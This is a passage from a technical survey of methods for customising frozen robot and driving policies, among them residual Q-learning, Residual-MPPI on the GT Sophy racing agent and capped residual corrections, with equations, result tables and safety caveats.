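Here r is the original reward, s′ is the next state, E is an average over the possible next states, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The term α ln Z(s′) is a smoothed version of the highest value available in s′. An action's value is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state.

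The customised policy should be optimal for the reward ωr + g, where g is the add-on reward and ω is the weight on the old objective. Its value, written Q̂, obeys the same kind of equation with its own temperature α̂:

(3) Q̂(s,a) = ωr(s,a) + g(s,a) + γ E[α̂ ln Σ exp(Q̂(s′,a′)/α̂)].

Nobody can solve this directly, because r is unknown. Li and colleagues instead look for the residual value R, which they define as the new value minus ω times the old one, R = Q̂ − ωQ. Subtracting ωQ(s,a) from both sides of (3) gives

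R(s,a) = ωr(s,a) + g(s,a) + γ E[α̂ ln Σ exp(Q̂(s′,a′)/α̂)] − ωQ(s,a).

Equation (2) says that ωr(s,a) − ωQ(s,a) equals −ωαγ E[ln Z(s′)]. Putting this in removes the original reward:

R(s,a) = g(s,a) − ωαγ E[ln Z(s′)] + γ E[α̂ ln Σ exp(Q̂(s′,a′)/α̂)].

The unknown Z is still there, and so is Q̂. From the definition of R and equation (1),

Q̂(s′,a′) = R(s′,a′) + ωα ln π(a′|s′) + ωα ln Z(s′).

The last term does not depend on the action a′, so it comes out of the sum as a common factor and out of the logarithm as ωα ln Z(s′). It contributes +ωαγ E[ln Z(s′)], which exactly cancels the negative term. With ω′ = ωα, what remains is

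R(s,a) = g(s,a) + γ E[α̂ ln Σ exp((R(s′,a′) + ω′ ln π(a′|s′))/α̂)].

Apart from R itself, the right-hand side contains only the add-on reward, the original policy's probabilities and settings that the designer chooses. An algorithm can start with a guess for R and improve it by applying the equation repeatedly. The customised policy is then

π̂(a|s) ∝ exp((R(s,a) + ω′ ln π(a|s))/α̂).

Adding ω′ ln π(a|s) to both sides of the equation for R leads to a simpler description. The sum R + ω′ ln π obeys the ordinary value equation for a problem whose reward is

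g(s,a) + ω′ ln π(a|s).

So customising the policy is equivalent to maximising the add-on reward plus a term that penalises each action according to how unlikely the original policy was to take it. Designers rarely know the temperature α, so they tune ω′ by trial and error. This loses the clear meaning of ω, which was the relative weight of the old and new rewards.

### A test in a car park

Li and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car that has to park in a given slot. The add-on reward penalised touching the boundaries of the parking slots. They trained R with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, and ran each policy for 4,000 episodes.

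| Policy | Parked successfully | Never touched a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.09% | 57.61% |
| Residual Q-learning | 98.73% | 96.09% |
| Original reweighted by add-on values alone | 84.07% | 70.39% |
| Trained directly on both rewards | 99.34% | 74.24% |

The third policy is the original policy reweighted by long-run values for the add-on reward, which are computed as if parking did not matter later on. This amounts to multiplying two policies together. In one example, the car using this policy got stuck before it reached the slot. The policy trained directly on both rewards should have been at least as good as the customised one on the combined objective, but it touched boundaries far more often. Li and colleagues attribute the difference in behaviour mainly to approximation errors in the networks, so the 96% partly reflects how particular training runs turned out.

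For problems with a few discrete actions, they also used tree search to customise a policy without further training. Their highway car chose among five manoeuvres, and the add-on reward favoured the right-hand lane. The car's average position moved from 0.46 to 0.96 (0 is the left lane and 1 the right), and the share of drives it finished without a collision went from 97% to 98%. The search used the simulator's own dynamics, so its predictions were perfect. Sophy's steering and throttle, by contrast, are continuous, and Wang and colleagues had to learn the car's dynamics from data.

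### Planning with a frozen policy

Residual-MPPI replaces the tree search with model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which plans by trying many random variations of a plan. At every control step, it does the following:

1. Starting from the car's current state, it takes the original policy's most likely action, uses a learned dynamics model to predict the next state, and repeats this until it has a short plan.
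2. It makes many copies of the plan and adds random noise to the actions in each.
3. It simulates each copy in the dynamics model and adds up g + ω′ ln π along the way, discounting later steps. A further small term corrects for how the sampling was done.
4. It gives each copy a weight proportional to exp(S/λ), where S is its score and λ is a temperature, and moves the plan by the weighted average of the noise.
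5. It sends only the first action to the car, observes the new state and starts again.

Suppose three copies change the steering by +0.04, −0.02 and −0.05 and score 0, −1 and −3. With λ = 0.5, the weights are about 88%, 12% and 0.2%, so the steering changes by about +0.033, close to the best copy's +0.04. A higher λ would spread the weight more evenly.

For Sophy, each plan had 15 steps and the planner tried 500 copies. The game accepted ten commands a second, so a plan covered a second and a half, and the planner had a tenth of a second to simulate 7,500 steps. A reward at the end of the plan counted only about 4% as much as an immediate one. The add-on reward was zero on the course and a steeply growing penalty outside it.

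The dynamics model consisted of two neural networks that predicted the car's motion from its recent history, while the planner got the position of the track edges from a known map. For the zero-shot version of the planner, Wang and colleagues trained the networks on about 2,000 laps driven by Sophy with some noise added to its actions. For the few-shot version, they also trained the networks on about 100 more laps driven by the planner. Neither version changed Sophy's weights.

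Residual-MPPI cannot easily customise a policy that produces samples without giving their probabilities, such as the diffusion policies described in the introduction.

It also gives a weaker guarantee than the formula for π̂ suggests that actions will stay within the policy's support. A copy containing an action with probability zero would score minus infinity and get no weight. But the planner executes an average of the remaining copies, which can be an action the policy would never take. If some copies pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the average may hit it. This is less likely when the copies differ from a single plan only by small noise.

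### The racing results

Wang and colleagues ran each agent for 30 laps. They compared the planner with Residual-SAC, which uses a version of residual Q-learning, trained in advance, to add a correction to Sophy's actions.

| | Lap time | Off-course steps per lap | Laps of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy 1.0 | 117.77 s | 93.13 | |
| Residual-MPPI, zero-shot | 123.34 s | 9.03 | about 2,000 |
| Residual-MPPI, few-shot | 122.93 s | 4.43 | about 2,100 |
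| Residual-SAC | 130.00 s | 0.87 | over 80,000 |

The few-shot planner removed 95% of Sophy's off-course steps and made each lap about five seconds (4.4%) slower. At ten steps a second, this cut the time spent off the course from about nine seconds a lap to less than half a second. The planner changed Sophy's actions noticeably in corners but hardly at all on the straights, where most of the predicted paths already stayed on the course.

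Some loss of speed is unavoidable, because Sophy gained part of its advantage by driving on the grass. Nobody has measured the fastest possible lap that stays on the course, so it is unclear how much of the planner's five-second loss was avoidable. Residual-SAC certainly lost more time than it had to, since it kept to the middle of the track. It had the fewest violations, but it needed nearly 40 times as much data, and it still could not complete a lap after 2,000 laps of training.

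None of the methods eliminated the violations. Wang and colleagues describe the planner's remaining ones as minor, with the car slightly touching the edge of the course. They counted the steps in violation but did not report how far the car went off course, so their figures can't confirm this. They also did not report collisions, although Sophy's original rewards penalised hitting walls and other cars. The tests show that the planner met the new requirement most of the time, but not whether Sophy kept its other safety-related behaviours.

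### Why the planner needs the old probabilities

Wang and colleagues also tested a planner without the ln π term. It still started each plan from Sophy's actions but scored the copies only on whether they stayed on the course, and it could not finish a lap. They point out that a car can trivially meet this objective by staying still. The ln π term rules this out, since Sophy would almost never stop in the middle of a race.

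The parked car shows what is wrong with the objective, but in the simulator the car left the track completely at the first corner. This was probably because the planner planned only a second and a half ahead. A copy could stay on the course for that long and still enter the next part of the corner too fast or at a bad angle. Another planner, which also had the original reward, failed in the same way, and Wang and colleagues attribute its failure to its short horizon.

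Equation (1) explains why probabilities help with this. Rearranged, it reads

α ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − α ln Z(s).

The right-hand side compares the long-run value of one action with the smoothed best value in that state. If braking too late would ruin the lap ten seconds later, a well-trained policy gives late braking a low probability now. The planner can therefore account for consequences beyond the end of its plan without simulating them.

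Simpler tests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, show that the term does not always matter. Ant is a four-legged robot whose policy earned reward for moving along one axis. The add-on reward was for moving along the perpendicular axis. The table gives average rewards over 500 episodes.

| Ant | Original task | Add-on task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 6,177 | 157 | 6,334 |
| Planner without ln π | 5,093 | 1,011 | 6,104 |
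| Residual-MPPI | 5,985 | 862 | 6,847 |

Without ln π, the planner lost 1,084 points on the original task and gained 855 on the new one, so the robot would have scored higher overall with no customisation. Residual-MPPI lost 192 points and gained 705. But on three other simulated robots the two planners had almost identical totals, so starting from the original policy's plan was evidently enough to preserve the old behaviour there. The ln π term matters most where the new objective competes with the old one or leaves it out.

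A similar failure occurs when people supervise a machine and stop it if it does something unacceptable. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes an experiment with a simulated lunar lander and a supervisor that intervened whenever the craft descended too quickly near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground. An agent trained with residual Q-learning, which kept the original policy's probabilities in the objective, learned to land.

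They also prove that, as the weight on the original policy shrinks towards zero, the interventions act as a constraint and ln π becomes the reward for choosing among the behaviours that satisfy it. This holds if some policy can avoid interventions altogether. Even a tiny weight on the original policy can therefore determine almost everything that the constraint leaves open. This helps only if the original policy contains useful information about the task. When Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy that was trained only on the intervention signal and landed successfully in nearly half its attempts, residual Q-learning made no meaningful difference.

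### What the original policy has to get right

The derivation assumes that the original policy is optimal for some reward, which is mathematically a very weak condition. For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, we can define the reward as r = α ln π(a|s). Then Q = α ln π and ln Z = 0 satisfy equations (1) and (2), so the policy is optimal for that reward and the cancellation works, however badly the policy drives. But the assumption that this hidden reward is what the designers wanted can fail.

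Customisation therefore also preserves bad habits. Sophy was likely to cross the grass at certain corners, so ln π favoured crossing it there, and the add-on penalty had to overcome that preference. Wang and colleagues explain that a larger ω′ should give faster laps but more off-course steps, while too small a value gives slower laps and more off-course steps. Their test results with different values were consistent with this. No setting of ω′ can separate Sophy's skill in taking corners from its habit of cutting them, because the same probabilities encode both.

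Customisation also works less well when the original policy is inaccurate. Li and colleagues made a weaker parking policy by training it to imitate the first. It parked successfully in 70.91% of episodes and avoided the boundaries in only 11.27%. Customisation raised these figures to 83.59% and 66.07%. Parking improved because the boundary penalty helped guide the car into the slot, but about a third of episodes still included a violation. Residual-MPPI was similarly less effective on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose hind-leg angle it was supposed to limit. The average angle fell by about 86% when the planner used a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but by only about 15% with an imitation of that policy.

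Li and colleagues also note that the original policy has to be a good guide in the states that the customised policy reaches, which may differ from those it was trained on. Im, Lim and Lee (2026) test this severely in *ProxPI*. They took policies that had learned, without obstacles, to drive a wheeled robot to a target and to reach with a simulated arm, and then blocked the direct route. Their score is zero if the robot collides and approaches one if it reaches the target and stays there. Residual-MPPI scored 0.985 for driving and 0.990 for reaching when nothing was in the way, but it collided in all 50 runs of both tasks when the obstacle was added.

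Ordinary MPPI, which ignored the learned policies, scored 0.997 and 0.984 with the obstacle. It had an advantage because its objective included the target's location. Residual-MPPI was given only the penalty for hitting the obstacle and had to infer the target from the original policy, as a customer without the original reward would. The comparison shows that the blocked tasks were easy for a planner given the target's location, but not that another method could have solved them with only the information Residual-MPPI had.

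Part of the problem is that Residual-MPPI restarts from the original policy's plan at every control step, so it discards any detour it had begun to work out. Suppose that the best plan lies one metre to the side of the original, and that each round of planning closes 30% of the remaining gap. After ten rounds, a planner that keeps its previous plan is within 3 centimetres of the best one, while a planner that restarts each time is still 70 centimetres away. Im and colleagues prove a general form of this result and show that it does not depend on the number of samples. In their experiments with a simpler planner that restarts in the same way, even the largest number of samples they tried did not prevent the failures.

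The paper's own method keeps its previous plan and adds a penalty for distance from the original policy's plan. It scored 0.989 and 0.983 with the obstacle, though like ordinary MPPI it had access to the target. It too failed when the penalty was too strong.

These results help explain why Residual-MPPI did well with Sophy. Keeping a racing car off the grass takes small changes to a line that is already nearly right, and a plan that starts from Sophy's actions can find them. Avoiding an obstacle across the route takes a completely different line. Restarting from the original policy preserves its skills but can stop the planner from avoiding a new hazard. Even a very large penalty does not help if none of the sampled plans avoids the hazard.

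The dynamics model has to be accurate too. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the zero-shot planner's excursions to the model's prediction errors, and the 100 extra laps roughly halved off-course steps. Training the model to predict only one step ahead instead of five raised the zero-shot planner's off-course steps from 9.0 to 13.2 and the few-shot planner's from 4.4 to 7.1. Small errors accumulate along a plan, and in some of the MuJoCo tests a longer horizon made the results worse.

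However, the planner worked well when the car itself changed. The researchers replaced the hard tyres with soft ones, which neither Sophy nor the dynamics model had been prepared for. Over ten laps, Sophy's off-course steps rose from 93.1 to 131.5. The zero-shot planner had 8.3 and the few-shot planner 3.9, about the same as on hard tyres. Because the planner replans from the car's actual state ten times a second, it can correct some of its prediction errors before they build up. Both tyre types were tested only in simulation, though, and a real car would differ in many more ways.

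### The link with KL-regularised training

As the introduction noted, training with a KL penalty can amount to policy customisation. In *Residual Policy Gradient*, Wang and colleagues treat it as a special case of a more general method, which trains a policy π̂ on the reward

g + ω′ ln π(a|s) − α̂ ln π̂(a|s),

in which the last term rewards randomness. If ω′ and α̂ both equal some number b, the last two terms combine into −b ln(π̂/π), and the average of that is −b times the KL divergence of the new policy from the original. Ordinary KL-regularised training therefore ties two weights together that a designer could set separately. Pronovost and colleagues prove the corresponding result for residual Q-learning with a penalty on interventions, provided that the original policy gives every action some probability.

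The robot arm example from the introduction shows the effect of separate weights. For a single decision with no later steps, the customised probabilities are proportional to π^(ω′/α̂) · exp(g/α̂). In the table, α̂ is fixed at 1 and the add-on rewards are fixed at 0, 1 and 3.

| | Original | ω′ = 0.5 | ω′ = 1 (KL penalty) | ω′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (slow) | 90.0% | 38.9% | 75.7% | 96.8% |
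| B (faster) | 9.9% | 35.1% | 22.6% | 3.2% |
| C (unsafe) | 0.1% | 26.0% | 1.7% | 0.002% |

With ω′ = 2, the formula squares the original policy's action probabilities, so the unsafe action becomes rarer than it was originally, even though it earns the highest add-on reward. This helps when the original policy avoided the danger. The same setting would make Sophy even more likely to cross the grass wherever that was already the likely choice.

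Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on three MuJoCo robots, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They report the best of five training runs.

| Total reward | Original policy | PPO with KL penalty | PPO with separate weights | Trained on both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,357 | 5,419 | 5,488 | 5,556 |
| Hopper | 5,134 | 3,864 | 4,401 | 5,143 |
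| Ant | 4,875 | 4,019 | 5,568 | 6,185 |

Separate weights did better than the KL penalty in every case, but on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, both methods did worse than leaving the policy unchanged. The advantage on Ant may simply come from a stronger pull towards the original policy, because the researchers set ω′ to 0.01 with separate weights and to 0.0001 with the KL penalty. They don't report results for the KL penalty with ω′ at 0.01.

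The total also doesn't show how much of the old behaviour was lost. On Ant, the reward for the original task fell from 4,581 to 1,341 with separate weights and to 369 with the KL penalty. A customised policy can improve the combined objective and still lose most of what it was meant to keep, if the add-on reward is large enough to offset the loss. If the original task had included a safety requirement, the total would not have shown that the policy had stopped meeting it.

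The link with KL-regularised training also suggests a different explanation for an earlier failure. When Li and colleagues added a KL penalty to the reward in the parking task, the car almost never parked. They concluded that staying close to the original policy was not enough to preserve its skill. But the car also failed to learn to park when they trained it on the reward g + ω′ ln π, which in theory has the same solution as residual Q-learning. The failures may therefore be due more to the difficulty of learning long-run values from a reward that contains ln π than to the objective itself. Residual Q-learning avoids this difficulty by learning only R, and Residual-MPPI avoids it by scoring short plans directly.

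Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. Developers commonly train a chat model to give answers that score highly, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original model. If the original model's probabilities reflect an implicit reward for writing as people do, this training maximises that reward and the new score together, but only on the training prompts.

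## Adding a learned correction to a robot's actions

Residual Q-learning adds a learned term to the values of actions, but a simpler method adds one to the action itself. At every step, the frozen policy outputs a motor command, a small trained network outputs a correction, and the robot executes the sum. Training the correction requires a reward and a robot or simulator, but nothing from the original policy except its outputs.

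Two groups published the idea in 2018. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, wrote the corrected policy as

π′(s) = π(s) + f(s),

where π is the original policy and f is the correction. Since π never changes, f can treat it as part of the environment, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train f. The original policy can even be a hand-written program. In one of their six simulated tasks, such a program had to push a block to a target. When they cut the friction coefficient from 1.0 to 0.18, it pushed the block off the table. After a million simulator steps, the corrected policy got the block to the target.

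In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) trained a correction to a hand-written controller on a real robot arm. The task was to insert a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. The hand-written controller alone succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts when the blocks were straight, but in only 2 of 20 when they stood at an angle. After less than three hours of training, the corrected controller succeeded in 20 of 20 and 15 of 20 attempts respectively. Johannink and colleagues name exploration as a safety concern in manufacturing, because reinforcement learning has to try actions before their effects are known.

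### Capping the correction

*Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to policies learned from demonstrations. These were diffusion policies and the Behavior Transformer, which chooses one of several typical actions and then adjusts it. Training used a sparse reward, given only when the robot completed the task.

Random exploration is a problem in precise tasks when rewards are sparse. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tasks, a robot must insert a peg into a hole with 3 mm of clearance. Suppose this takes 20 accurate steps in a row. If random corrections spoil one step in ten, the robot still succeeds 12% of the time and can learn from those successes. If they spoil half of the steps, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. Yuan and colleagues saw this problem early in training when they left the correction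 unlimited. They also found that unlimited corrections often grew larger than the original actions and destroyed the behaviour they were supposed to refine.

Their method restricts exploration in two ways. It limits each component of the correction to between −α and α, where α = 1 is close to having no cap. It also introduces the correction gradually. At each training step, the robot adds the correction with probability ε, which rises from 0 to 1 over a set period, and otherwise executes the original action alone. In the peg example, if ε is 0.1 and half of the corrections are still harmful, the success rate would be about 36% instead of one in a million.

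The table lists the Behavior Transformer's success rate before correction and the cap used for each of the eight simulated tasks. The taps and chairs differed from those in the demonstrations.

| Task | Original success rate | Cap α |
|---|---|---|
| Stack a cube on another | 71% | 0.03 |
| Insert a peg | 15% | 0.3 |
| Turn on a tap | 41% | 0.2 |
| Push a swivel chair | 18% | 0.2 |
| Open a door | 78% | 0.3 |
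| Reorient a pen | 65% | 0.3 |
| Hammer a nail | 23% | 0.3 |
| Move a ball to a target | 20% | 0.2 |

With the correction, success rates were near-perfect on all eight tasks when the policy received object positions directly. The method also worked with camera images on the four tasks tested that way. Corrections without the cap and the gradual schedule improved the diffusion policy on three of six tasks and did poorly with the Behavior Transformer. The strongest alternative trained a new policy and used the old one only to bring the robot near the goal. It beat the original policy in about half of the cases but doesn't keep the original's way of moving.

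Fine-tuning the original policies generally failed. Yuan and colleagues attribute this partly to the critic, which starts with random weights and so gives the policy bad feedback. In the cube task, the robot misplaced the cube after 100 updates and struggled to pick it up after 200. Yuan and colleagues implemented these comparisons themselves, and fine-tuning did better in some later tests by other researchers.

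These results are all task success rates. Yuan and colleagues also show in videos that the corrected robots move more smoothly than robots trained by reinforcement learning alone, but they don't report collisions or contact forces. They rewarded success at the original task, so their experiments don't test whether a capped correction can satisfy a new requirement.

### What the cap guarantees

In any given state, the cap keeps the executed command within α of the original policy's proposal in each component. This may still allow a large difference, because Yuan and colleagues usually set α close to the size of the actions in the demonstrations, and a correction of that size can cancel an ordinary action or double it. They chose the cap to make learning work, and safety might require a much smaller one.

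Even with a small cap on each correction, the corrections can add up over several steps. Suppose the original motion clears an obstacle by 3 cm and each correction moves the hand by at most 1 cm. At least 2 cm of clearance remain after one step, but no clearance is guaranteed after three. If nothing pulls the hand back, it can drift 5 cm in five steps, enough to hit the obstacle.

How far the hand drifts over many steps depends on how the original policy responds when the hand is in the wrong place. The table gives the greatest possible drift for three invented responses.

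| Response to existing drift at each step | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it unchanged | 1 cm | 2 cm | 3 cm | 4 cm | 5 cm |
| Removes half of it | 1 cm | 1.5 cm | 1.75 cm | 1.88 cm | 1.94 cm |
| Increases it by 20% | 1 cm | 2.2 cm | 3.6 cm | 5.4 cm | 7.4 cm |

In the second row the drift never reaches 2 cm, so at least 1 cm of clearance remains however long the robot runs. In the third row the guarantee no longer holds after three steps, and the drift then grows faster and faster. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) proves a general upper bound on how far a robot can stray from a reference path when its actions contain errors of limited size. The bound grows exponentially with time. With the original policy's path as the reference and the capped correction as the error, it allows for drift like that in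 the third row, though the actual drift may be much smaller.

Whether corrections add up also depends on the type of command. In Yuan and colleagues' cube task, each action specifies how far to move from the current position, so corrections add up as in the example. Their robot hand instead receives target angles for its joints. A fixed shift in those targets doesn't accumulate in the same way unless the original policy responds by choosing different targets.

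Yuan and colleagues say small corrections work so well because errors accumulate. An imitation policy often fails when its small errors add up until the robot is in a situation the demonstrations didn't cover, and a slight adjustment in time can bring it back. But slight adjustments can also take a robot off a safe path, and the cap on their size doesn't prevent this.

A cap that varies with the robot's state can give a longer-lasting guarantee. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) starts from a controller with a stability certificate, which is a proof that the controller keeps returning the arm to its planned path despite disturbances of limited size. At every step, a filter calculates the largest correction the controller can tolerate and shrinks any that exceed it. The aim is to keep the arm within a fixed distance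 of its path, whatever the learned network outputs. If that distance were 2 cm and the obstacle 3 cm from the path, the arm would always clear it. However, the method requires a stability certificate, which a neural network trained on demonstrations does not normally have.

Even a capped correction can produce actions outside the original policy's support, the set of actions it could take in a given state. If the policy always takes the same action in a state, any nonzero correction produces an action it would never have taken there. This can be useful, because avoiding a new shelf may require a movement that nobody demonstrated. But tests of the original policy's actions cannot cover all the corrected ones.

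If a policy sometimes goes left around an obstacle and sometimes right, a small correction usually shifts both routes without merging them. Yuan and colleagues sampled 1,000 actions in one state of the cube task and found that the two peaks in the original distribution remained after correction. However, their correction network usually sees only the robot's observations, not which route the original policy has chosen. A shift to the left would then move the left-hand route away from the obstacle and the right-hand route towards it.

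Limiting the correction to a small size also has drawbacks. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) argues that a policy trained on few demonstrations may propose actions too far from the best ones for a small correction to reach. It instead uses a network that takes the proposed action as input and outputs a complete action, so even a single action is no longer guaranteed to stay close to the proposed one. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that when the correction is tiny compared with the original action, the critic's value estimates barely distinguish good corrections from bad ones.

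### Correcting only where the original policy is unsure

A cap applies equally in every situation, though the original policy may need correcting in only a few. In *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025) add the correction only when a measure of the original policy's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They tried two measures: the distance between the current state and the nearest state in the training data, and the disagreement among several policies trained for the same task.

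In simulated tests of lifting a block, moving a can and fitting a nut onto a bolt, the method beat all the alternatives, including Policy Decorator, when the original policy mixed several Gaussian distributions. When the original was a diffusion policy, the method came first on two of the three tasks and matched a fine-tuning method on the third. The fine-tuning method improved slowly but steadily, whereas the success rate with corrections fell at first, during exploration. In a version of the can task that used images, applying corrections everywhere, regardless of uncertainty, cut the success rate to 0% before it recovered. On a physical robot, any failed attempt during such a drop could cause an accident.

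The threshold shrinks to zero during training, so in the end the correction acts everywhere, and the method does not guarantee that the robot keeps its original behaviour where the policy is confident. Dodeja and colleagues also tried a constant threshold, which would have preserved that guarantee, but the robot then could not improve on the original policy's performance. Letting the threshold fall to a minimum above zero gave a lower final success rate than letting it fall to zero.

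The approach also assumes that a confident policy is a correct one. This assumption failed in two simulated kitchen tasks whose training data included undirected play. When uncertainty was measured by distance to the training data, the corrected policy could not outperform the original, though the disagreement measure did better. The assumption is weaker still for a requirement added after training. A policy trained on hundreds of repetitions of a movement will still be confident when that movement drives the robot's hand into a newly installed shelf, and the method would not correct it until the threshold had fallen far enough. Dodeja and colleagues measured progress on the task but not violations of any constraint.

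### Corrections that start at zero

A correction network with random initial weights disturbs the original policy from the first step. Silver and colleagues avoided this in 2018 by initialising the network's last layer to zero, so that it at first outputs zero for every input and the corrected policy starts out identical to the original. They also noticed that a badly trained critic can spoil even a perfect starting policy, so they first trained the critic alone and kept the policy fixed until the critic's error fell below a threshold.

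Several designs from 2026 use the same zero start. *Residual Compliant Policy* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a robot arm that flips boxes and cubes with a fingertip. The correction shifts only the arm's target position, while the original policy still controls its orientation and stiffness. During training, the robot adds random exploration around the zero correction, so its movements differ slightly from the original's even at the start, and after the first update the zero start no longer guarantees anything.

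*Relation Before Action* (Zhang, Gao and Xu, 2026) combines a zero start with a cap, but adds the correction to the scores from which a policy computes its action probabilities. The cap therefore limits how much those probabilities can change. If no score can change by more than α, no action can become more than e^(2α) times as likely as before. With α = 0.5, an action with a probability of 0.1% could rise to at most 0.27%, and the set of possible actions stays the same. The limit again applies to each step separately, so with the same α, a particular sequence of five actions could become up to 148 times as likely.

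A gate can keep the learned correction at zero under chosen conditions. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) correct for motors that respond weakly when hot, overloaded or short of voltage. Their network rescales each command and adds an offset, and a gate multiplies both changes by a number between 0 and 1. When the temperature, current and voltage readings are all in their normal ranges, the gate is exactly zero and the command is unchanged. In 60 paired simulations under normal conditions, the actions and paths were identical with and without the network.

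When the gate is fully open, the network can scale a command up or down by as much as 75% and add or subtract up to 0.30. A command of 0.4 can therefore become anything from −0.2 to 1.0, so the correction can reverse the direction of a movement. Average success under simulated stress rose for all 18 combinations of policy and task, but success did not rise in every condition. One policy's success rate at stacking blocks fell from 11% to 1% when the voltage was low. On a real arm with two overheated joints, success rose from 70% to 85%, with 20 trials for each figure. Sagar and Senanayake state that the gate does not establish stability or safety under stress, and they report only task success. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026), which uses a similar gate, also claims no formal guarantee of safety.

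### Contact forces, emergency stops and collisions

Jiang and colleagues measured something closer to safety. Their reward penalises contact force above a limit, and a training episode fails if the force or speed reaches the level at which the real robot would stop. An episode also fails if the robot reaches the goal unsafely, for example by sliding an object it should flip. On the real robot, they tested the policies with objects in unfamiliar positions, heavier and more slippery objects, and shoves during the movement. The original policy succeeded in 35 of 40 trials and the corrected one in all 40. In the cube task, the average peak force fell from 10.0 to 8.5 newtons, and in the other tasks it was similar or lower, although the robot worked 7–18% faster.

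This is the clearest evidence here that a correction can improve performance without making contact more violent. Including the force limit in the reward probably helped. But a few contacts can be dangerous even when the average peak force is low, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the force exceeded the limit.

Training the correction on a real robot is itself risky. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) reports emergency stops while a robot learned to put plugs into holes. Excessive force or a joint reaching its limit could trigger a stop. The robot stopped 15 times in an hour when it trained autonomously, and 2 times when a person guided it. Jiang and colleagues avoided this risk by training in simulation, but their approach depends on how well the simulator reproduces real contact.

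Collisions were much more frequent in *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026), which trained corrections for simulated industrial robots that drive to a goal. Two versions, built on different original policies, collided in 21% and 24% of episodes and reached the goal in the rest. Late in training, both corrections increasingly made the robots drive faster than the original policies would have, by up to 0.15 metres per second. The robots arrived sooner, but collisions did not fall correspondingly. These figures come from training, when the robots were still exploring different actions, and finished policies usually do somewhat better.

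## Guiding a robot's motion with clicks and sketches

A learned correction needs training before the robot can use it, which is too slow for a person who sees the robot reaching for the wrong bowl. In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) let that person click on a camera image, sketch a path or push the arm by hand, and a frozen policy then produces a motion that fits the input. They worked mainly with diffusion policies that had learned several behaviours from demonstrations. Without such input, these policies pick a behaviour more or less at random.

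### Alignment and constraint satisfaction

Wang and colleagues measure alignment and constraint satisfaction. Alignment is how well the robot does what the person wants. When the person chooses between tasks, it is the percentage of interactions in which the robot attempts the intended task. When the person sketches a path, it depends on the distance between the sketch and the robot's plan. Constraint satisfaction is the percentage of plans that avoid collisions or complete the task they attempt, even if the person intended a different one.

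A robot can score 100% on constraint satisfaction while ignoring the person, or score perfectly on alignment by following a sketch through a wall. The demonstrations already respected the constraints, so constraint satisfaction measures how much of the policy's original competence survives steering, rather than how the policy handles a new hazard.

To steer the policy, the method needs a formula for how badly a plan fits the input. For a click, the camera's depth reading turns the pixel into a point z in space, and the formula is the average distance between z and the positions s₁ to s_T in the plan:

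ξ = (1/T) · Σ ‖s_t − z‖.

For a sketch, the formula compares each position with the corresponding point on the sketch. A push by hand overwrites the first few steps of the plan, so it needs no formula.

The researchers compared six strategies:

- *Random sampling* runs the policy unchanged.
- *Output perturbation* replaces the start of the plan with the person's push, or with the start of the sketch, and the policy continues from there.
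- *Post-hoc ranking* draws a batch of plans and executes the one that fits best, which is a form of best-of-N.
- *Biased initialisation* begins denoising from a noisy copy of the person's input instead of pure noise.
- *Guided diffusion* pushes the half-formed plan towards the input at every denoising step.
- *Stochastic sampling* gives the same push but repeats the step several times at each noise level before moving to the next.

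The first three methods work with any policy that generates plans. The others need a diffusion policy and access to its starting noise or partly denoised plans, but they don't need gradients through the network. With ranking, the robot executes only plans that the policy might have produced anyway, but guided diffusion doesn't guarantee this.

### Adding and multiplying

A good plan is both likely under the policy and close to what the person asked for. Multiplying the probability distributions for these two requirements, rather than adding them, captures this because the product is small wherever either distribution is small.

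Suppose a policy passes a wall on the left or the right with equal probability and never drives into it. A careless sketch, converted into probabilities, gives 30% to the left, 60% to the wall and 10% to the right. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling gives 75% to the left, 25% to the right and nothing to the wall. Averaging them instead leaves a 30% chance of driving into the wall.

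According to Wang and colleagues, guided diffusion approximates the sum and stochastic sampling approximates the product. Both methods add the same two gradients, and adding the gradients of log-probabilities multiplies the probabilities, so one would expect both to give the product. Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, explain why guided diffusion does not. An ordinary denoising step assumes that the distribution at each noise level is a blurred version of the desired final distribution. But blurring two distributions and then multiplying them generally gives a different result from multiplying them first and then blurring.

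Suppose, for example, that the policy places the hand around 0 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and a click at 4 cm acts as a distribution of the same width. Their product centres on 2 cm. Early in denoising, noise might widen the policy's standard deviation to 2 cm while the click's stays at 1 cm. The policy then has less influence, and the product centres on 3.2 cm. As the noise falls, the centre moves back to 2 cm. A sampler that takes one small step at each noise level lags behind this shift and finishes at about 2.4 cm on average, too close to the click. If it repeats the step at each level until it settles, it finishes at 2 cm.

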